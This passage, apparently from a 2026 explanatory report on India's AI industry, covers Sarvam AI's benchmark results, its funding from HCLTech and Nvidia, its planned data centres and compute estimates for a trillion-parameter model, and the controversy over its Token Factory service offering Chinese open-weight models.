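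Sarvam-105B did better on a group of agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps, beating GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3. Both new models also scored higher than Sarvam-M, which had scored 8. Sarvam's own tables are much more favourable and show the 105B roughly level with its rivals in mathematics and general knowledge.

The index does not measure how well a model serves speakers of Indian languages, which was Sarvam's aim. To test that, Sarvam wrote 110 prompts, translated them into 22 languages and had Google's Gemini 3 judge pairs of answers. Sarvam-105B won about 90% of the comparisons. The company has published the prompts, but a developer's own test with an AI judge is weaker evidence than an outside test. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index and shows no score for Sarvam-105B on the new version, so readers cannot tell from it whether the gap has changed.

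Raghavan had replied to this kind of criticism before the scores came out. Asked about the distance from GPT-5, he said people should not judge the effort by "where a model stands today", because sovereignty matters over the long term. He also conceded that companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars were "clearly ahead". Sovereignty is a reason for India to train its own models, but it does not support Kumar's claim about moats. The evidence so far shows that a small company can build a usable model for tens of millions of dollars, but does not show that it can match the best ones.

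### Frugality, rivals and imported chips

In Business Today, Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the firm AI & Beyond, praised Sarvam's achievement but worried about the lesson people might draw from it. "Sometimes we take too much pride in frugality," he said. He called a cluster of about 4,000 GPUs modest by global standards and thought teams like Sarvam's could become far more relevant with enough capital and compute.

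The difference in scale is very large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to 2.4 million to 3.6 million H100s on its lower estimate of the total. Kumar's distinction between jugaad and efficiency does not address Bindra's argument, because Bindra did not criticize the quality of the work. In practice, Sarvam seems to agree with Bindra. Raghavan said the company could "achieve much more" with greater resources, and it later announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, as Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

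Kumar's argument about moats also applies to Sarvam. If models are getting cheaper to build, larger companies can add Indian languages at little cost. Nvidia added them within months. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the company used an open Google model to translate English documents into Indian languages, producing about 2.5 trillion tokens in twelve languages and another 327 billion in ten more. Sarvam's collection for Sarvam-1 had 2 trillion. Nvidia offers the text to other model builders, which could help both Sarvam and its competitors.

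Efficiency does not remove the need for foreign hardware either. Raghavan described sovereignty to Business Today as a stack of layers, from energy and chips through models to applications, and said that Sarvam worked on the models. Of chips he said, "We are not in that race today. We will have to import." He thought this might change in perhaps five years. A more efficient model lets India import fewer GPUs for the same work, but a supplier or a foreign government could still cut off the supply. Some of Sarvam's efficiency also comes from kernels written for particular Nvidia GPUs, which ties the company more closely to Nvidia.

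Kumar has put more emphasis on who controls the data centres. In September 2026 he said that India had access to GPUs and now needed data centres outside the reach of the Patriot Act, a US law that widened the government's powers to obtain data. Indian-owned data centres in India might meet that need, but their GPUs would still come from abroad.

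## Nvidia's investment and Kumar's plans for more compute, 2026

The government's allocation of GPUs to Sarvam lasted six months. To train a much larger model and serve more customers, the company needed GPUs it could count on for years. During 2026 it signed data-centre agreements with two Indian states, raised $308 million and took on Nvidia as a shareholder. In July Kumar announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, about ten times the size of Sarvam-105B.

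### Data centres in Tamil Nadu and Odisha

In January, Sarvam signed a memorandum of understanding with Tamil Nadu for a "Sovereign AI Park", in which it would invest ₹10,000 crore (about $1.1 billion), as Sivapriyan reported in *Sarvam AI to invest Rs 10k crore for Sovereign AI Park*. That was at least twenty times everything Sarvam had raised by then, so most of the money had to come from someone else.

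A similar agreement with Odisha followed in February. PIB, the government's press bureau, gave the planned capacity as 50 megawatts in Odisha and 20 in Tamil Nadu, where IIT Madras is also a partner. Developers measure data centres in megawatts because the power supply limits how many GPUs they can run. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. On that estimate, the Odisha site could run about 25,000 GPUs and the Tamil Nadu site about 10,000.

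Odisha wants to become a "net exporter of compute", according to *Odisha's Rs 20,000 Cr AI Hub*. In *Sarvam Announces Sovereign AI Partnerships with Indian States*, Sarvam AI says it is pursuing the project because India's AI growth will be "compute-constrained unless sovereign capacity is built at scale". Kumar himself does not appear to have said anything similar about either agreement.

In July the Indian IT services company HCLTech took on the Odisha data centre. It planned to spend ₹14,257 crore ($1.48 billion), including money from the state government, according to GDN Online's *India's HCLTech to set up $1.48 billion AI data centre*. A week earlier HCLTech had announced that it was entering the data-centre business and planned to invest ₹3,500 crore. Sarvam will contribute its models, which HCLTech will use to build applications for companies and government bodies, according to the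 stock exchange filing described in Outlook Business' *HCL Tech, Sarvam to set up AI data center in Odisha*.

This too was a memorandum of understanding. BTW Media's *HCLTech plans AI data centre in Odisha* noted that the partners had not disclosed the facility's capacity or construction timetable. The site is therefore unlikely to supply compute for the model Kumar announced the same month.

### The money, and Nvidia's share of it

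In June Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech led the round with $150 million, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). In September Business Standard credited HCLTech with the whole $234 million, apparently mistaking the round's total for HCLTech's share. IT Brief India reported that Sarvam planned to use the money for research on its next large model and to secure "large-scale compute infrastructure".

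A further $74 million followed in August from Nvidia, Activate, Glade Brook Capital, Gaja Capital and others. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) could leave readers thinking that Nvidia paid most of it. Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* gives Nvidia's stake as 1.66% and the valuation after the investment as about $1.51 billion:

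1.66% × $1.51 billion = about $25 million

If Nvidia bought its whole stake in this round at this price, it invested $25 million, a third of the August money and 8% of the $308 million. Glade Brook's 1.33% is worth about $20 million. Nvidia's $25 million would rent 2,000 H100s for a year at about ₹140 per GPU per hour, roughly the lowest price under the IndiaAI Mission.

Nvidia earns money when Sarvam, or a cloud company serving Sarvam, buys its GPUs, and as a shareholder it also gains if Sarvam becomes more valuable. These interests mostly align, and some of the $25 million will probably return to Nvidia through Sarvam's spending on compute. Critics call such deals circular because the seller helps fund demand for its own product. The sum is too small to matter much to Nvidia's sales, but it could affect Sarvam's choices. With Nvidia as a shareholder, Sarvam may get more engineering help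 and perhaps earlier access to scarce GPUs. It also has another reason not to switch to a different maker's chips, besides the software that already ties it to Nvidia.

The stake does not give Nvidia control. The founders kept 38.44%, and the Indian government's expected holding of 1% to 2% is about the same size as Nvidia's. Reports of the deal mention no board seat, no guaranteed supply of GPUs and no requirement to buy them from Nvidia, though the full terms do not appear to be public.

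Kumar does not seem to have commented publicly on Nvidia being both a supplier to Sarvam and a part-owner of it. In a LinkedIn post after the funding round, he wrote that he was most excited by "our shot at building frontier-class AI systems from India". He added that Sarvam was "assembling the team, the compute, and the deployment engine" to do this. The excerpts quoted by Entrepreneur India do not mention Nvidia.

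In June, Kumar had discussed what a ban on Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, meant for India. In Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), he gave the warning quoted in the title, and he thought the ban would help more people see the need for sovereignty. He was talking about AI models, but the distinction also applies to Nvidia's technology, which Sarvam can use but does not own. Nvidia has held a small stake in Sarvam since August.

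### A model with a trillion parameters

Kumar announced the new model at Sarvam's first developer conference, in Bengaluru at the end of July. According to Kanchwala, Kumar said that Sarvam was training it from scratch in India to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and that he expected it within six months. That would be by about the end of January 2027. The company also appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, previously of Mistral, as an adviser on the project.

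Sarvam has not published the design, including how many parameters the model will use for each token, so any figure for the compute is an estimate. Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion. If Sarvam kept the proportions of its 105B model, the new one would use about 100 billion. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, close to what Sarvam used for its last two models, the rule of thumb gives:

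6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

These totals are three and nine times the compute for Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B together.

Sarvam has access to about 2,000 Blackwell chips and wants to increase that to 10,000, as Dhruvaraj reported in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026). A B200, the Blackwell model tested on Sarvam-30B, has a peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second at the usual training precision. At 30% of peak:

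2,000 GPUs × 2,250 trillion × 0.3 = 1.35 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

That is slightly more than the 4,096 H100s from the government could manage. The final pre-training run would take 25 days for the smaller estimate and 77 for the larger. Kumar's timetable is possible on the GPUs Sarvam already has, if it can use them all for training. But there is little room to spare, because trial runs and reinforcement learning can easily double the total, and Sarvam also needs GPUs to serve its customers. With 10,000 GPUs, the same runs would take five to fifteen days, leaving far more time to experiment and recover from mistakes.

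The larger cluster would be expensive. Even at the H100 price of ₹140 an hour, renting 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost about ₹1,226 crore ($127 million), and Blackwells cost more. Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026 was ₹45.1 crore, according to Dhruvaraj. The $308 million would cover the rent for less than two and a half years, even if Sarvam spent none of it on salaries or data. HCLTech's data centre could eventually reduce that cost, but the two companies have not said how much capacity Sarvam would get or what it would pay.

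The model had not been released by mid-November. On the 17th, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam planned to launch it "soon". The company's newest release that month was an improved version of its existing model, which Kanchwala covered in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

### "Access to GPUs"

Kumar spoke about India's compute again in September, at the Global Fintech Fest. He called 2026 "year one of India building its own AI" and predicted that India would lead the world in adoption and scale over the next decade, at prices a billion people could afford. He said India now had its own models, access to GPUs and a growing pool of talent. Business Standard paraphrased the remark about GPUs rather than quoting it.

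He also said that Sarvam served 400 million API calls a day, meaning requests from other companies' software. Sarvam had reported 10 million a day at its July conference. The business may have grown quickly, but a fortyfold rise in six weeks suggests that the two figures measure different things.

Kumar thought India still had to build "token factories" and data centres that the US Patriot Act did not cover, so that companies would have more control over their data. A token factory is a data centre that runs AI models for customers, who pay for the tokens the models read and write and don't have to manage GPUs. Kumar was recommending a kind of service that his own company, Sarvam, had started selling in July.

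Indian ownership may not be enough to keep data from US authorities. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data held abroad more directly than the Patriot Act, lets them demand data from companies under American jurisdiction wherever it is stored. In July Sarvam also announced an office in San Francisco, and a US court might decide that this puts the company under American jurisdiction.

The evidence from the autumn largely supports Kumar on GPUs. In early 2024 Raghavan said that H100s were "actually not available in India". By October 2026 a senior official was complaining that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that cloud companies in the IndiaAI Mission had asked to sell capacity abroad, and that the government had agreed so that they could stay profitable until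 Indian demand grew.

The companies cannot offer foreign customers the Mission's prices. After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU-hour, with the H100 at around ₹140 and Intel's Gaudi 2 at ₹57. Officials expect the companies to charge more on the open market. If foreign buyers pay those rates, Indian firms without a subsidy will have to compete with them for the same GPUs.

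Approvals under the Mission give an idea of its spare capacity. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite a count by the news site ThePrint of ₹1,275 crore in subsidies committed by 8 October. At the average price, that would rent all 38,000 of the Mission's GPUs for about four months if the state paid the full rent, or ten months if it paid 40%. The Mission had taken more than a year and a half to approve that much. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a smaller official figure of 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. That is about half of Sarvam's allocation alone, so it probably leaves out the companies building foundation models.

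Even when GPUs are spare, not everyone has access to them. By ThePrint's count, foundation-model builders received 83% of the subsidies, and researchers and students received 0.8%. Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Venkatanarayanan, a digital policy researcher, blame the use of committees to choose who gets compute. Kumar was speaking for India, but his company is among the few that have benefited most from the scheme.

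Sarvam also needs thousands of recent GPUs on one fast network. The first bidding round brought in 12,896 H100s and 1,480 newer H200s, but they were divided among ten companies. Yotta is probably the best source of larger clusters. Puri wrote in February, in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, that more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs powered Yotta's cloud. If all of them are running, Yotta alone has twice as many as Sarvam wants. However, Puri's post is Nvidia publicity, and Yotta's earlier deliveries ran late.

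The government is still adding capacity. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning cloud companies and pass it on to applicants. The companies get a secure income, but the state bears the risk that nobody wants the hardware. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argued that compute gets cheaper without public money and that GPUs go out of date within a few years, so the state should spend more on Indian-language data. The official's complaint about weak uptake strengthens that argument, at least as a case against buying so far ahead.

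### The dispute over Chinese models

On 17 November Sarvam opened its service to developers and businesses under the name Token Factory. Besides Sarvam-105B, it offered Google's Gemma and several Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. All are open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own GPUs. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), one layer of software sends each request to a suitable GPU, another stores parts of earlier prompts so that the model need not process them again, and a third runs the model. The service processes the prompt and generates the reply in separate stages, as did the fastest set-up in Nvidia's tests of Sarvam-30B.

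Critics attacked the launch online within days. Sarvam was selling access to Chinese models after receiving some of the first subsidised GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission and becoming one of the best-known advocates of Indian independence in AI. On the day of the launch, Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a "digital colony". "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said. Running DeepSeek on GPUs in India keeps the data in the country, but the model is still imported.

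Kumar replied in an interview with Bloomberg, which Business Standard published as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). "We haven't changed our motto. We continue to build AI models for India," he said, adding that building models takes a lot of capital and that selling tokens brings in revenue to sustain the business. Sarvam said it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. At an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, that would bring in about $16 million a year, more than three times the company's revenue in the year to March. The commercial case is plausible, but Sarvam could come to depend on Chinese models to pay for its Indian ones.

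Both founders insisted that the government had not paid for the service, and said it ran on separate infrastructure financed by Sarvam's investors. Raghavan said, "Those chips are entirely funded by private money." The central government backed the founders on 25 November, denying any misuse of IndiaAI support. It said it had given the aid for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

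The dates fit this account. Sarvam's six months of access to government GPUs had probably ended by January, ten months before Token Factory opened, and the company had raised $308 million in between. Neither side has published records showing which GPUs run the service, and it is unclear whether Sarvam has received a later allocation. Even if the service runs on separate hardware, the broader complaint remains, because public support for training helped build the company that private investors then funded. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan thought such questions were legitimate but less important than the government policies that had shaped Sarvam's commercial choices.

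Kumar's distinction between access and ownership partly supports using the Chinese models. Once Sarvam has downloaded a model's parameters, the developer cannot switch that copy off, whereas an American company could cut off access to a model it runs on its own servers. Sarvam still has no say in how DeepSeek trains the next version or whether DeepSeek releases it.

Raghavan's main argument for the service was that it keeps users' data in India. But a data centre in Navi Mumbai or Odisha can lose customers' data as easily as one abroad. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan wrote that underground markets now sell prompts and replies taken from companies that run AI models, reportedly for around $1,000 per terabyte, and that India has no mature security standard for such companies.
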